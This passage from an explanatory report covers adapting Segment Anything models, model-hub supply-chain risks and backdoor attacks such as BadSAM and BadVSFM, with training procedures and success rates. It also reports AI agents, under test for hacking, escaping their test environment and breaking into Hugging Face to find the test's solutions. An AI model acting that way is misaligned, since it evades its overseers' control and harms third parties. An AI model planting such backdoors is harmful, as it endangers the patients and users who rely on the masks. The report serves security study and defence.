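3. They attached the result to the features in that layer, so the frozen weights processed the image together with the added information.

The vector for layer i is P<sub>i</sub> = MLP<sub>up</sub>(GELU(MLP<sub>tune,i</sub>(F<sub>i</sub>))), where F<sub>i</sub> is the summed description, GELU is the nonlinear function, and the two MLPs are the small networks. Adding fine detail makes sense for camouflage, because an animal can match the colour of its background while its texture still differs slightly at the edge.

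Chen and colleagues call the added vectors "prompts", but the vectors vary by image, unlike a learned prompt, which is fixed after training. The team also trained the mask decoder, starting from SAM's weights, and gave it no user prompt. The finished model therefore always looks for the kind of target it was trained on.

The camouflage version was trained on about 4,000 images and the shadow version on 1,330, using four data-centre processors. For camouflage, the table gives the structure measure used in the previous section. For shadows, it gives the average of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so an empty mask would score 50%.

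| Test | Measure | SAM | SAM-Adapter | Best other method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, CHAMELEON | Structure | 0.727 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| Camouflage, CAMO | Structure | 0.684 | 0.847 | 0.792 |
| Camouflage, COD10K | Structure | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.809 |
| Shadows, ISTD | Error (lower is better) | 40.51% | 1.43% | 1.55% |
| Polyps, Kvasir-SEG | Dice | 0.778 | 0.850 | 0.824 |

These improvements are large, but the adapters may not account for all of them. The researchers prompted SAM with a grid of points or a box around the whole image, neither of which specified the shadow as the target. Any training that identified the target would have helped. Training the decoder must also have contributed something, and the scores do not separate its effect from that of the adapters.

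The paper claims the best results to date in detecting camouflaged objects and shadows. But on the CAMO dataset its model scored 0.847, below the 0.876 that Ji, Fan and colleagues reported at about the same time for the best specialised model.

Researchers have repeated this approach with each new base model. In *SAM3-Adapter*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply it to SAM 3 and again claim the best results on several tasks. *Prompt-Free and Efficient SAM2 Adaptation for Biomedical Semantic Segmentation via Dual Adapters* (2026) freezes the mask decoder as well and trains only the new modules. In *SAM3-UNet*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine SAM 3's image encoder with an adapter and a small new decoder. Training takes less than 6 GB of graphics memory, so many gaming computers have enough.

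### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, also leaves the original weights frozen. Much of a transformer consists of matrices, tables of weights that convert one vector into another. LoRA adds a correction to some of these matrices and stores it in a compact form:

W' = W + BA

Here W is the frozen matrix, W' is the customised one, and B and A are two narrow matrices that the user trains. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is much smaller than m or n.

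SAM's largest image encoder works with vectors of 1,280 numbers, so retraining a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix means adjusting 1,638,400 values. At rank 4, B and A have 1,280 × 4 = 5,120 values each, or 10,240 together, which is about 0.6% as many. To compute the correction, A reduces the input vector's 1,280 numbers to four, and B turns those four back into 1,280. The correction at each such matrix can therefore respond to only four features of the input, which are determined by training.

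Unlike an adapter, LoRA has no nonlinear function between its two matrices, so a user can multiply B by A, add the result to W and save an ordinary complete model that runs as fast as the original. If they keep the LoRA file separate, they can remove it to restore the base model.

LoRA corrections can be applied to different matrices. According to *CVP-BAA* (2026), a paper on adapting SAM to medical images, an early version called SAMed applied LoRA in the image encoder, to two kinds of matrix that control how patches exchange information. Liu and colleagues instead froze SAM 3's image encoder and applied LoRA to the prompt encoder, detector and tracker.

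Kazakov and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on SAM 3 and found that LoRA performed about as well while training far fewer values. On the three medical datasets, LoRA trained 2.19 million values, about 0.5% of the 458 million trained in full fine-tuning. Its Dice scores there were higher by at most 0.011. LoRA also scored higher on materials in photographs, 0.716 to 0.680, while full fine-tuning scored higher on overhead images, 0.630 to 0.615. The team used three random seeds to repeat the evaluation but not the training, so they did not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs, and LoRA's small leads may not be real.

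Training more values did not reliably improve results. On colon tumours, LoRA was already competitive at rank 1. Another method, HiRA, trained 274 million values on the materials dataset and scored only 0.665.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also changed different parts of the model. In the colon tumour experiment, counting only the matrices that LoRA can adjust, full fine-tuning made 95% of its change in the mask decoder, whereas LoRA made 98% of its change in the image encoder. Two customised models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in which weights were changed.

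### How much data and computing LoRA needs

Nagaraju, Abrahamsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Cases Are All You Need*, tested how few labelled scans are enough to customise a model. Starting from MedSAM3, a medical version of SAM 3, they trained a separate LoRA for each of five organs in CT and in MRI. Each LoRA was trained on at most ten labelled scans. They then tested the models on a different dataset, AMOS22. The table compares the models' Dice scores on CT with those of MRSegmentator, a conventional tool whose developers used more than 2,600 labelled scans.

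| Organ, CT | MedSAM3 before LoRA | With LoRA, ten scans | MRSegmentator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.545 | 0.928 | 0.959 |
| Kidneys | 0.242 | 0.898 | 0.925 |
| Spleen | 0.249 | 0.898 | 0.952 |
| Pancreas | 0.084 | 0.711 | 0.811 |
| Gallbladder | 0.044 | 0.684 | 0.0004 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few scans. Increasing the number of scans from one to five improved average Dice by 10.6% on CT and 24.2% on MRI, while increasing it from five to ten added 4.4% and 3.5%. With ten scans, nnU-Net, a widely used conventional method that trains a new network for each task, reached a Dice score of only 0.39 on the pancreas in CT.

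MRSegmentator and a second tool, TotalSegmentator, both scored almost exactly zero on the gallbladder, which Nagaraju and colleagues present as a failure of existing tools. A more likely explanation is that the tools and the dataset use different numbers for the same organ. Nagaraju and colleagues took their own training scans from TotalSegmentator's public data, which include hundreds of labelled gallbladders, and a tool trained on such data would be unlikely to miss nearly every gallbladder in another dataset.

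The ten scans also involve many more than ten labels, since each scan can contain dozens of slices of the organ. The researchers used another 60 labelled scans to choose the rank and the length of training. Other users could copy those settings, but they would still need labelled scans of their own to check the result.

Training required comparatively little computing. It took three to five hours per organ on one 48 GB processor, compared with 8.5 to 11 hours for nnU-Net, and adjusted 18.5 million of the model's 859 million parameters.

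Liu and colleagues needed even less memory, at most 9 GB on a single consumer graphics card, to train their LoRA for surgical images. The LoRA has 8.32 million values, about 1% of the model. In one gallbladder operation, IoU on a grasping tool rose from 0.303 to 0.905, and in another, IoU on fat rose from 0.012 to 0.835. IoU on the liver, which SAM 3 already outlined well, rose from 0.926 to 0.969.

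The classes in their results tables seem to be among the easier ones. For a dataset of kidney operations, the lowest IoU they list is 0.392, but the overall average they report is 0.269.

### Learned prompts

The smallest change trains only the model's inputs and leaves its weights fixed. A user can replace the vectors that normally encode a click with vectors of arbitrary values, then adjust those values until the model produces the right masks for the training images. Twenty vectors of 256 numbers contain 5,120 values in total and take up about 20 KB. Another version trains a pattern that the user adds to the image itself.

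Learned prompts suit the unattended factory inspection described earlier, and they also make it easy to use one model for many tasks. Switching from scratches to dents means loading another tiny file.

A learned prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. *CVP-BAA* argues that such prompts are limited in how well they can represent local texture, fine anatomical structures and unclear boundaries. That paper proposes a competing method, but its argument is consistent with SAM 3's failures on sclerosis lesions and fine vessels, which persisted even with a perfect box prompt. A learned prompt may be enough for an object that the model outlines well once someone has pointed to it.

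### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

A model that learns a new task can lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues found what looks like a severe case when they tested both versions of Medical SAM3, for 2D and 3D images, on surgical video. On the liver in two operations, unmodified SAM 3 had an IoU of about 0.925, while neither version of Medical SAM3 exceeded 0.087. On the abdominal wall, SAM 3 scored 0.271 and both medical versions scored zero. There were exceptions, such as one electrical cutting instrument on which the 3D version scored 0.697 and SAM 3 scored 0.632.

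They suggest that full fine-tuning damaged what SAM 3 had learned from ordinary images. Wording could be another cause, because *Medical SAM3* used a single standard term for each kind of object in training, and the model may respond poorly to other terms. The experiment also does not show that LoRA prevents forgetting, because the two customised models had different training data and the surgical LoRA was tested only on surgery.

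MedSAM3 also did worse than its base model, SAM 3, on some scans. When Nagaraju and colleagues tested both models before adding LoRA, MedSAM3 was more accurate on all five organs in CT but less accurate on four of the five in MRI. On the liver in MRI, its Dice score was 0.331, compared with 0.453 for SAM 3. Both models were too inaccurate to use on those scans, but a hospital that chose MedSAM3 for its name would not have expected it to be less accurate than SAM 3 before fine-tuning.

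Customised models can also fail on images from other hospitals, which have different scanners, settings and patients, though the evidence is mixed. The LoRA for kidneys in CT lost only a modest amount of accuracy, scoring 0.93 on held-out scans from its own data source and 0.898 on AMOS22. For the heart, Nagaraju and colleagues trained with ten scans from one centre and tested on scans from others. The left ventricle scored 0.909 in CT, but the right ventricle scored 0.785 in CT and 0.637 in MRI. The best entry in a competition on the same dataset had reached 0.928 and 0.914, but it used 86 labelled scans, so the change of hospital does not explain the whole gap.

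Kazakov and colleagues studied a similar change by training models on overhead images of cities and testing them on images of the countryside. All three training methods lost accuracy. Full fine-tuning was still the most accurate on the countryside images, while LoRA's accuracy fell the least. Unmodified SAM 3 also did worse on these images, so some of the loss is due to their being harder to segment.

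A user who downloads a customised model therefore cannot rely on its published score, even if everyone involved was honest. They need to test it on their own images, including for anything the base model did well that they still want it to do.

### Why people use someone else's version

Getting labels is the main obstacle to customising a model. At the speed of the doctors in the COSMOS experiment, labelling the images behind Medical SAM3 from scratch would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Its developers instead used labels that others had already published. Labelling ten scans takes far less work, but an expert still has to outline the organ in each slice, and a hospital may not have ten patients with a rare disease.

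Medical scans are confidential, so hospitals often cannot pool them or send them to a company for labelling. A hospital that cannot release its scans may still be able to release a model trained on them. Other hospitals then benefit from the scans but cannot check them or their labels for mistakes.

Broader models need more computing. A single hospital can afford the few hours on one processor needed to train a LoRA that outlines the liver. A model covering ten types of scan takes much more, as does experimenting to find a good method. NVIDIA gave Kazakov and colleagues 32,000 processor-hours for their comparison.

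Skill matters as much. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* notes that there are still no principled guidelines for choosing which parts of SAM 3 to train. If a hospital had guessed wrong on the brain scans and trained only the detector, its model would have been no better than the one it started with, despite all the labelling. Downloading a version that someone else has already tested avoids that risk.

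LoRA has made customisation cheap enough that more users could do it themselves, but it has also made it easier for strangers to produce and publish models. The customised versions of SAM 3.1 on Hugging Face appeared within about five months of its release. The download count on SAM 3.1's page there is for Meta's own model, so it does not show how many people use the customised versions.

Even people who train their own version usually build on other people's work. Nagaraju and colleagues trained their LoRAs on labelled scans from TotalSegmentator's public data. They started from MedSAM3, whose developers had started from Meta's SAM 3. A hospital using one of the resulting liver models would depend on all four groups.

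## Who handles a customised model, and where tampering can enter

The liver model described above is a good example to follow from source to use because its history is public. Suppose a hospital downloads MedSAM3 and the liver LoRA from a model hub and runs them with a public software library. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with this model, but the hospital has to trust other people at seven points.

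### The seven hand-overs

| Hand-over | Who could tamper | What they control | What they must know | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer, or someone who republishes a copy | All the weights | Roughly how others will fine-tune the model, if the planted behaviour is to survive | Whether the file matches the developer's own copy |
| Training images | Anyone who collects or uploads images | Data | Which images the trainer will use | The images, if they are public |
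| Annotation | Annotators or their employer | Labels | The labelling rules and the trigger | A sample of masks, laid over the images |
| Fine-tuning | The party that trains the customised model | Data, labels, and the weights or added module | The base model, and how users are likely to test the result | Accuracy on the user's own images, and whether the frozen parts match the base |
| Hub or mirror | An uploader with a false name, a thief of login credentials, or an intruder at the hub | Every file the user receives | Which model name users will request | The account and its history, and a checksum (a fingerprint of the file) from the developer |
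| Loading code | The library's maintainers, or a publisher who adds custom code | Code on the user's computer | Which software the user runs | The source code |
| Use | Anyone who can edit the image or put an object in front of the camera | The input image | The trigger | The image and the mask |

Whoever fine-tunes a model has the most control over its behaviour. They can edit images and masks, change the training objective, and check before release that the model still performs well on clean images. An annotator controls only the masks but doesn't need access to the model, because normal training will reproduce a consistent error in the masks. Someone who supplies only images can't edit the masks, so they have to make the images themselves misleading.

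An attacker who plants a backdoor must also get the trigger into the user's images, or choose one that will appear there anyway. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign where a car's camera will see it, but a CT scan comes from the hospital's own scanner, so an outsider would need access to the patient, the scanner or the stored files to add a trigger.

The hospital can check some parts of the model more thoroughly than others. It can compare the weights of MedSAM3's frozen image and text encoders with Meta's, and any difference beyond rounding would need an explanation. The same comparison is little help with the detector, because legitimate fine-tuning changes those weights too, and the LoRA has no original to compare it with. The hospital can also look through the public training scans and check some of the outlines, which it could not do with another hospital's confidential scans.

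### Malicious files and malicious models

A malicious file runs the attacker's code on the user's computer when the user loads it. The code may steal passwords or let the attacker control the computer, and the file may contain a model that works perfectly or no model at all. A malicious model loads safely and runs no code of its own, but gives wrong masks when the trigger appears. The two need different defences, but writers often confuse them. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel's article for the security company Trend Micro, lists both as types of "model backdoor".

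Many malicious files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. An instruction can tell Python to call a function with particular values. The format allows harmful functions, so an attacker can choose one that runs a command on the computer. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model processes any images. Verma and Patel note that older files from PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, carry the same risk.

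Safe formats leave out instructions that the loading software could execute. Safetensors, a common one, stores an index giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies these numbers into memory.

Converting a model from pickle to safetensors doesn't remove a backdoor in its weights, because the conversion copies the weights exactly. In the driving-scene model that relabels cars as road, each weight is an ordinary number that could occur in a clean model. A malware scanner would find nothing in the converted file because the file would contain no code.

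An attacker can also hide malware in a model's weights. EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that Verma and Patel describe, stored it in the weights' least significant bits with minimal effect on the network's performance. The malware cannot start by itself, so the attacker needs another way to extract and run it.

### Code that comes with the weights

A safe format protects only the weight file. A hub repository usually also contains a configuration file, and sometimes Python code for building a model that the standard software does not support. A segmentation model with adapters may need such code, but one with a merged LoRA does not.

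Hugging Face's libraries have a trust_remote_code setting that is supposed to block custom code unless the user allows it. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran described flaws that let the code run anyway in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library fetched a model in two requests but checked for custom code only after the first. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could get code past the check. In Zafran's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds.

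Hugging Face had already fixed the flaws in a new version of Diffusers on 1 May. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, a more general Hugging Face library that can run SAM. According to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026), Zafran's researchers blamed the habit of treating downloads from AI repositories as passive data when parts of them can become executable code.

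### Malicious uploads

In 2026 researchers repeatedly found malware on Hugging Face. In May, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, reached first place on the site's trending list. It showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the attackers may have inflated both numbers. The page included instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack exploited the download count, one of the few signs a newcomer has that other people trust a model, and didn't depend on the model's weights.

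On 24 November, the software security company JFrog found fake models whose custom loading code stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had built them and infected its own machine while testing one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. One of the fakes contained no weights, yet Hugging Face's checks had not flagged it.

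Two days later, the malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. They had 2,428 downloads in total, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). All five were language models in GGUF, a format that stores weights and settings without the instructions that pickle files contain.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how two of them worked. The attacker stored a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that the software never reads. An update on 26 November then altered the chat template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt. From then on, each reply began with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The attack relied on the template and the attached program, not on altered weights, although the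 headline calls the models "poisoned".

SAM has no chat template, so this method would not work on it directly. But any publisher can replace a model's files under the same name after users have tested them. People who downloaded the two models before 26 November received the trojan without the command that started it, so testing the models' replies then would have missed the attack.

Some abuse of the hub doesn't involve a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Spaces (pages for hosting demonstrations) that led visitors towards password-stealing malware.

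### False names and unofficial copies

Software usually requests a model by its account name followed by its model name. If an owner gives up an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, old scripts and code from old tutorials may download the new owner's files. Hive Security, a secondary source, lists "namespace hijacking" among five ways to attack model repositories. Re-registration is therefore a recognised risk, but the listing is not evidence that anyone has used it to replace a segmentation model.

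A researcher, however, misled a company's employees by registering its name as an organisation on Hugging Face, according to Prompt Risk DB, a website that reproduces cases from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI. Employees took the account for the real one, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. An attacker in the same position could have added a backdoor to a clean model that the employees had trained themselves and would later download again.

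Unofficial copies appeal to people who cannot get what they want from the original developer. Some developers require users to apply for access to their weights, and people who are refused or do not want to wait may download a copy that someone else has uploaded. The uploaders of the five models in the malspark scan advertised them as "uncensored", which has a similar appeal.

Copies can also remain available after a hub disables a model. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models but one copy was still available on Ollama, another place to download models. None of these incidents involved restricted segmentation weights. Someone who used an unofficial copy of such weights without access to the official file could not compare the two, and would need a checksum that the developer had published separately to verify the copy.

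### Whether the July 2026 intrusion altered hosted models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the model hub Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. They got in by uploading malicious datasets, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. One weakness let the agents read secret files on those servers, and another let them run commands. Loading a malicious dataset can therefore be as dangerous as loading a malicious model file, and attackers can compromise the hub itself.

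Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It published a more detailed report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. The company found that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

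The agents also gained write access to Hugging Face's own source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company's review found no unauthorised changes in the code and that its published software packages matched their expected checksums.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents uploaded their own datasets and "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store an encrypted archive of private data. They also modified a private source code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged the change and it never reached a release. These changes seem to conflict with noze's summary, unless the review counted only changes that remained after the agents' branch was deleted.

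The agents added data to the hub, including files in at least one public repository, but neither company reports that they altered a hosted model, or images and labels that other people use for training. The conclusion that they altered none of these depends heavily on Hugging Face's own review, and noze points out that the July report had no independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI's account of hosted models is consistent with that review, and OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But OpenAI was responsible for the agents, so it is not a disinterested source either.

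According to OpenAI's report, before the break-in an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Users of customised models may have more reason to worry about this, because someone with such credentials could replace a developer's model without breaking into the hub, and users would receive the new files under the developer's name.

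### Evidence of backdoored segmentation models in real use

None of these incidents involved a segmentation model with a backdoor in its weights, and neither did any of Verma and Patel's four case studies, dated from 2022 to 2024. The closest is a 2023 case of poisoned models distributed through cloud registries, but they name neither the models nor any victims in their summary. Researchers have built many backdoored segmentation models in the laboratory, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of one in real use.

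The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such model exists, partly because the large searches look for malicious code. Verma and Patel cite a JFrog study that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The malspark scan found hidden programs and harmful commands in five repositories. A model whose only fault is in its weights would not appear in either count.

Testing the model's accuracy can reveal a backdoor only if the test images contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance in one image in a million, a hospital that checks 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of encountering it.

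Even if the trigger did appear, the staff might not suspect an attack, because a clean model also sometimes returns an empty mask. A doctor who gets one will probably draw the outline by hand and move on. To confirm a backdoor, someone would have to save the image, reproduce the failure, find the part of the image that caused it, and check that a clean model did not fail in the same way.

The absence of reported backdoors in segmentation models is weak evidence that none are in use if such backdoors are unlikely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a backdoored model is in use somewhere, and a 5% chance that it would have been exposed by now. The lack of reports should then lower the 20% estimate only to about 19%. If the chance of exposure were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

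The attackers' motives are a better reason to think such backdoors are rare on public hubs. Most of the criminals in these incidents wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, which a malicious file can provide as soon as the victim runs it. A backdoored segmentation model is useful only to someone who benefits from a wrong mask and can get the trigger into the right image. Such an attacker probably has a particular victim in mind and may prefer to supply the model directly, bypassing public scans.

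## When the third party who fine-tunes the model is the attacker

A third party who fine-tunes a model for others controls both the training and the weights that users download. Researchers have built two attacks that use this control. BadSAM hides a backdoor in an adapter for the original SAM. BadVSFM, developed by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, hides one in SAM 2 and in models built on it.

### BadSAM: an adapter that works as advertised

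In *BadSAM*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on a general image segmentation model. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) published a two-page version under the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference.

The attack exploits SAM's poor results on camouflaged animals. Users who need to find such animals look for a customised version, and the attacker publishes one online. The attacker has SAM's public weights and knows which task and dataset the users care about. They lack the resources to retrain the whole model, so they train adapters instead.

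The attacker works in two stages:

1. They add adapters to SAM in the same way as SAM-Adapter, the honest method described earlier.
2. They train the adapters on a mixture of clean and poisoned images. In the experiment, Guan and colleagues altered 10% of the training images by pasting a Hello Kitty-style icon into the lower right corner. They also replaced the mask of the animal with a mask of the icon.

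The resulting model outlines the animal in an ordinary picture. When the icon is present, it outlines the icon and leaves the animal out.

The attacker trains only the adapters in the 2023 version of the paper, and also trains the mask decoder in the 2024 version. Neither choice would look odd to a user, because SAM-Adapter's developers trained the decoder too.

The table gives the results on CAMO, one of the camouflage datasets from the earlier tests. The weighted F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a mask covers more of the target and less of everything else. The last row compares the model's output with the attacker's chosen mask, so a high score there means the model outlined the icon.

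| Model and images | Structure measure | Weighted F-measure | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adapter, clean images | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Backdoored adapter, clean images | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Backdoored adapter, images with the icon | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The backdoor barely affects the model's performance on clean images. The structure measure falls by 0.02 and the weighted F-measure rises by 0.01. Guan and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

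The attacker's advertisement is also largely true. In the SAM-Adapter tests on CAMO, the adapter raised SAM's score from 0.684 to 0.847. Those tests used the largest SAM and BadSAM used the smallest, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who tried the backdoored adapter on camouflaged animals would see most of the improvement they had hoped for.

### What BadSAM's scores leave open

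Guan and colleagues did not report how the honest adapter behaves on images with the icon, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the backdoor. The icon stands out and always sits in the same corner, which makes it easy to segment. If the honest adapter also outlined the icon, SAM's tendency to outline regions with sharp edges would account for some of the 0.92.

The error score helps to narrow down what the model's mask covers. The icon is 15% as wide and 15% as high as the image, so it covers at most 2.25% of the area. On images with the icon, the model got only about 1% of the pixels wrong. If an animal filled 15% of a picture, a mask of the animal alone would get about 17% of the pixels wrong, because it would include the animal and miss the icon. A mask of both would get 15% wrong.

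The backdoored adapter must therefore have missed the animal in nearly every picture, unless the animals were tiny. A clean adapter is trained to find camouflaged animals, and there is no obvious reason a bright icon would make it miss them. The backdoor is probably real, but nobody has measured how much more often the backdoored adapter misses the animals than a clean one would when the icon is present.

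The experiment also shows little direct harm. Anyone who looks at the picture will see the icon and notice that the mask is on it instead of the animal. Guan and colleagues call their results preliminary and list less conspicuous triggers as future work. They also suggest that a backdoor could stop certain users from getting sensitive information out of a model.

BadSAM targeted SAM-Adapter, which takes no user prompt, so the training alone determines what the model outlines. Attacking SAM 2 is harder because users point at the object they want, and the attacker has to make the model ignore their prompts.

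### Why ordinary poisoning failed on SAM 2

Zhang, Sun and colleagues published BadVSFM in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They first tried ordinary poisoning on SAM 2, adding a trigger to 5% of the training frames, replacing the true masks of those frames with empty ones, and fine-tuning the model in the usual way.

The experiments used four triggers from earlier research. BadNets uses a solid patch, and Blended mixes a faint texture into one corner. WaNet warps the whole image slightly. FIBA, developed for medical images, alters the image's coarse patterns of light and dark.

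None of the four worked. On DAVIS, a benchmark of short everyday videos, the attack success rate (ASR) with a point prompt was between 3.4% and 4.0%, not far above the 2.1% for a clean SAM 2. With a box or mask prompt, it was zero. On LVOS, a benchmark of longer videos, the ASR was zero with every prompt type.

To find out why, the team compared the image encoder's gradients for pairs of frames with and without the trigger. A gradient gives the direction in which training would change the weights to reduce the error on a particular image. The team measured the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

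For a backdoor to work, the encoder has to learn to represent clean and triggered frames differently. Under BadNets-style poisoning, the gradients from the two kinds of frame had an average similarity of roughly 0.27, and only 4.8% of the pairs had a negative value. Both kinds pushed the encoder in similar directions, so training did little to separate them. Under BadVSFM, the average was −0.214, and 95.2% of the pairs were negative.

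These numbers support the explanation less strongly than the paper implies. A cosine of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to alignment. BadVSFM's training also explicitly rewards the encoder for treating triggered frames differently, so opposed gradients are to be expected and do not prove that aligned gradients caused BadNets to fail.

The team also mapped which parts of a frame the encoder draws on most. In the model with BadNets-style poisoning, the maps of triggered and clean frames looked almost identical, with most of the attention on the main object and none concentrated on the patch. In the BadVSFM model, the maps of triggered frames had a small, strong peak exactly where the patch was. The paper shows only a few examples of each. The maps also cannot explain why WaNet failed, because it changes the whole frame and has no patch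 to attend to.

The other obstacle is the user prompt, which marks the object's location in the decoder. A poisoned example trains the decoder to return nothing even when the click is on a clearly visible object, while 95% of the training frames train it to return the object.

Research on adversarial examples supports this part of the explanation. *Vanish into Thin Air* names "directional guidance from the prompt" as one of two main reasons why attacks that fool SAM work less well on SAM 2. The other is the way SAM 2 links consecutive frames.

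Poisoning alone may still work on SAM 2, even though these four triggers failed. Zhang, Tian and colleagues report success rates of about 0.91 on a small version of SAM 2, using poisoned images and masks without a special training objective. They used an optimised trigger instead of a standard one, and tested still photographs from a set of 2,187 images of chemistry experiments and similar scenes, while BadVSFM's tests used video.

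The two teams may also have counted success differently, as explained earlier. Zhang, Tian and colleagues do not report which prompts they used on SAM 2 or how accurate the model remained on clean images.

### Training the encoder and the decoder separately

BadVSFM avoids the conflict by training the two parts of the model one after the other, with a different goal for each.

The attacker first trains only the image encoder, pulling the embedding of every triggered frame towards that of a single image the attacker has chosen. The same training keeps the embeddings of clean frames close to those from an unpoisoned copy of the encoder. Afterwards, a triggered frame showing a dog and one showing a bus have nearly the same embedding, which represents neither object clearly, so when a user clicks on the dog, the embedding at that point no longer describes a dog.

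The attacker then freezes the encoder and trains the mask decoder to turn the embedding of a triggered frame into an empty mask, whichever kind of prompt the user gives. On clean frames, the decoder learns to match the output of a decoder without the backdoor.

Only someone who controls the training can do this. A person who only supplies images and masks can affect what the model is trained to output, but cannot specify the embedding it should produce along the way.

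Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested each stage on its own, using the BadNets patch on DAVIS. In the table, IoU is the average on clean frames.

| Part trained | ASR, point | IoU, point | ASR, box | IoU, box | ASR, mask | IoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 94.4% | 0.389 | 94.5% | 0.726 | 39.5% | 0.865 |
| Decoder only | 3.9% | 0.512 | 0% | 0.784 | 0% | 0.847 |
| Encoder, then decoder | 93.0% | 0.556 | 92.2% | 0.852 | 48.3% | 0.895 |

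This experiment is better evidence than the gradients because it changes one thing at a time. Training only the decoder barely worked, as expected if the embedding still described the object clearly. Training only the encoder made objects vanish under point and box prompts, even though that training never used an empty mask. Presumably the attacker's chosen image gives the decoder nothing to outline.

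Encoder training alone also badly damaged the model's accuracy on clean frames. With a point prompt, the second stage, which trains the decoder, raised IoU from 0.389 to 0.556 and left the ASR almost unchanged. For point and box prompts, the decoder stage therefore mostly hides the attack. With mask prompts, it also raised the ASR from 39.5% to 48.3%.

Anyone with enough computing power to fine-tune SAM 2 can also insert the BadVSFM backdoor. On a server with eight data-centre graphics processors, ordinary fine-tuning on DAVIS took 98 minutes and BadVSFM took 167.

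### How the user's prompt affects the attack

The next table gives the ASR on DAVIS when the attacker alters 5% of the training frames and wants the object to vanish.

| Trigger | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, ordinary poisoning | 3.4–4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended, with BadVSFM | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
| BadNets, with BadVSFM | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| WaNet, with BadVSFM | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
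| FIBA, with BadVSFM | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

The results on LVOS are similar, with 95.1%, 94.3% and 64.0% for Blended. On both datasets, WaNet and FIBA, which are meant to be invisible, are less reliable than the visible patch and texture, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice may have to accept more failures.

Point and box prompts provide little protection, but a mask prompt lowers the attack's success rate considerably. The mask gives the object's location and full shape in the first frame, so it restores some of the information that the altered encoder removed. A point gives only a location, and a box adds only a rough extent.

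However, users should not rely on mask prompts as a defence. The team used the true mask from the benchmark, and a quickly drawn mask would contain less information. The ASR also counts only frames in which the output mask is completely empty. With the BadNets patch, 51.7% of the frames under a mask prompt still had at least one pixel marked, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report how accurate those masks were, and some may have been nearly empty.

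The attacker can also strengthen the backdoor by poisoning more of the training data. Increasing the poisoning rate from 5% to 15% raised the attack success rate under mask prompts from 48.3% to 74.3%, while IoU on clean frames stayed at about 0.89. An attacker who does the training can use a high rate because nobody else needs to see the data, whereas someone who poisons another person's dataset has to keep the rate low to avoid discovery.

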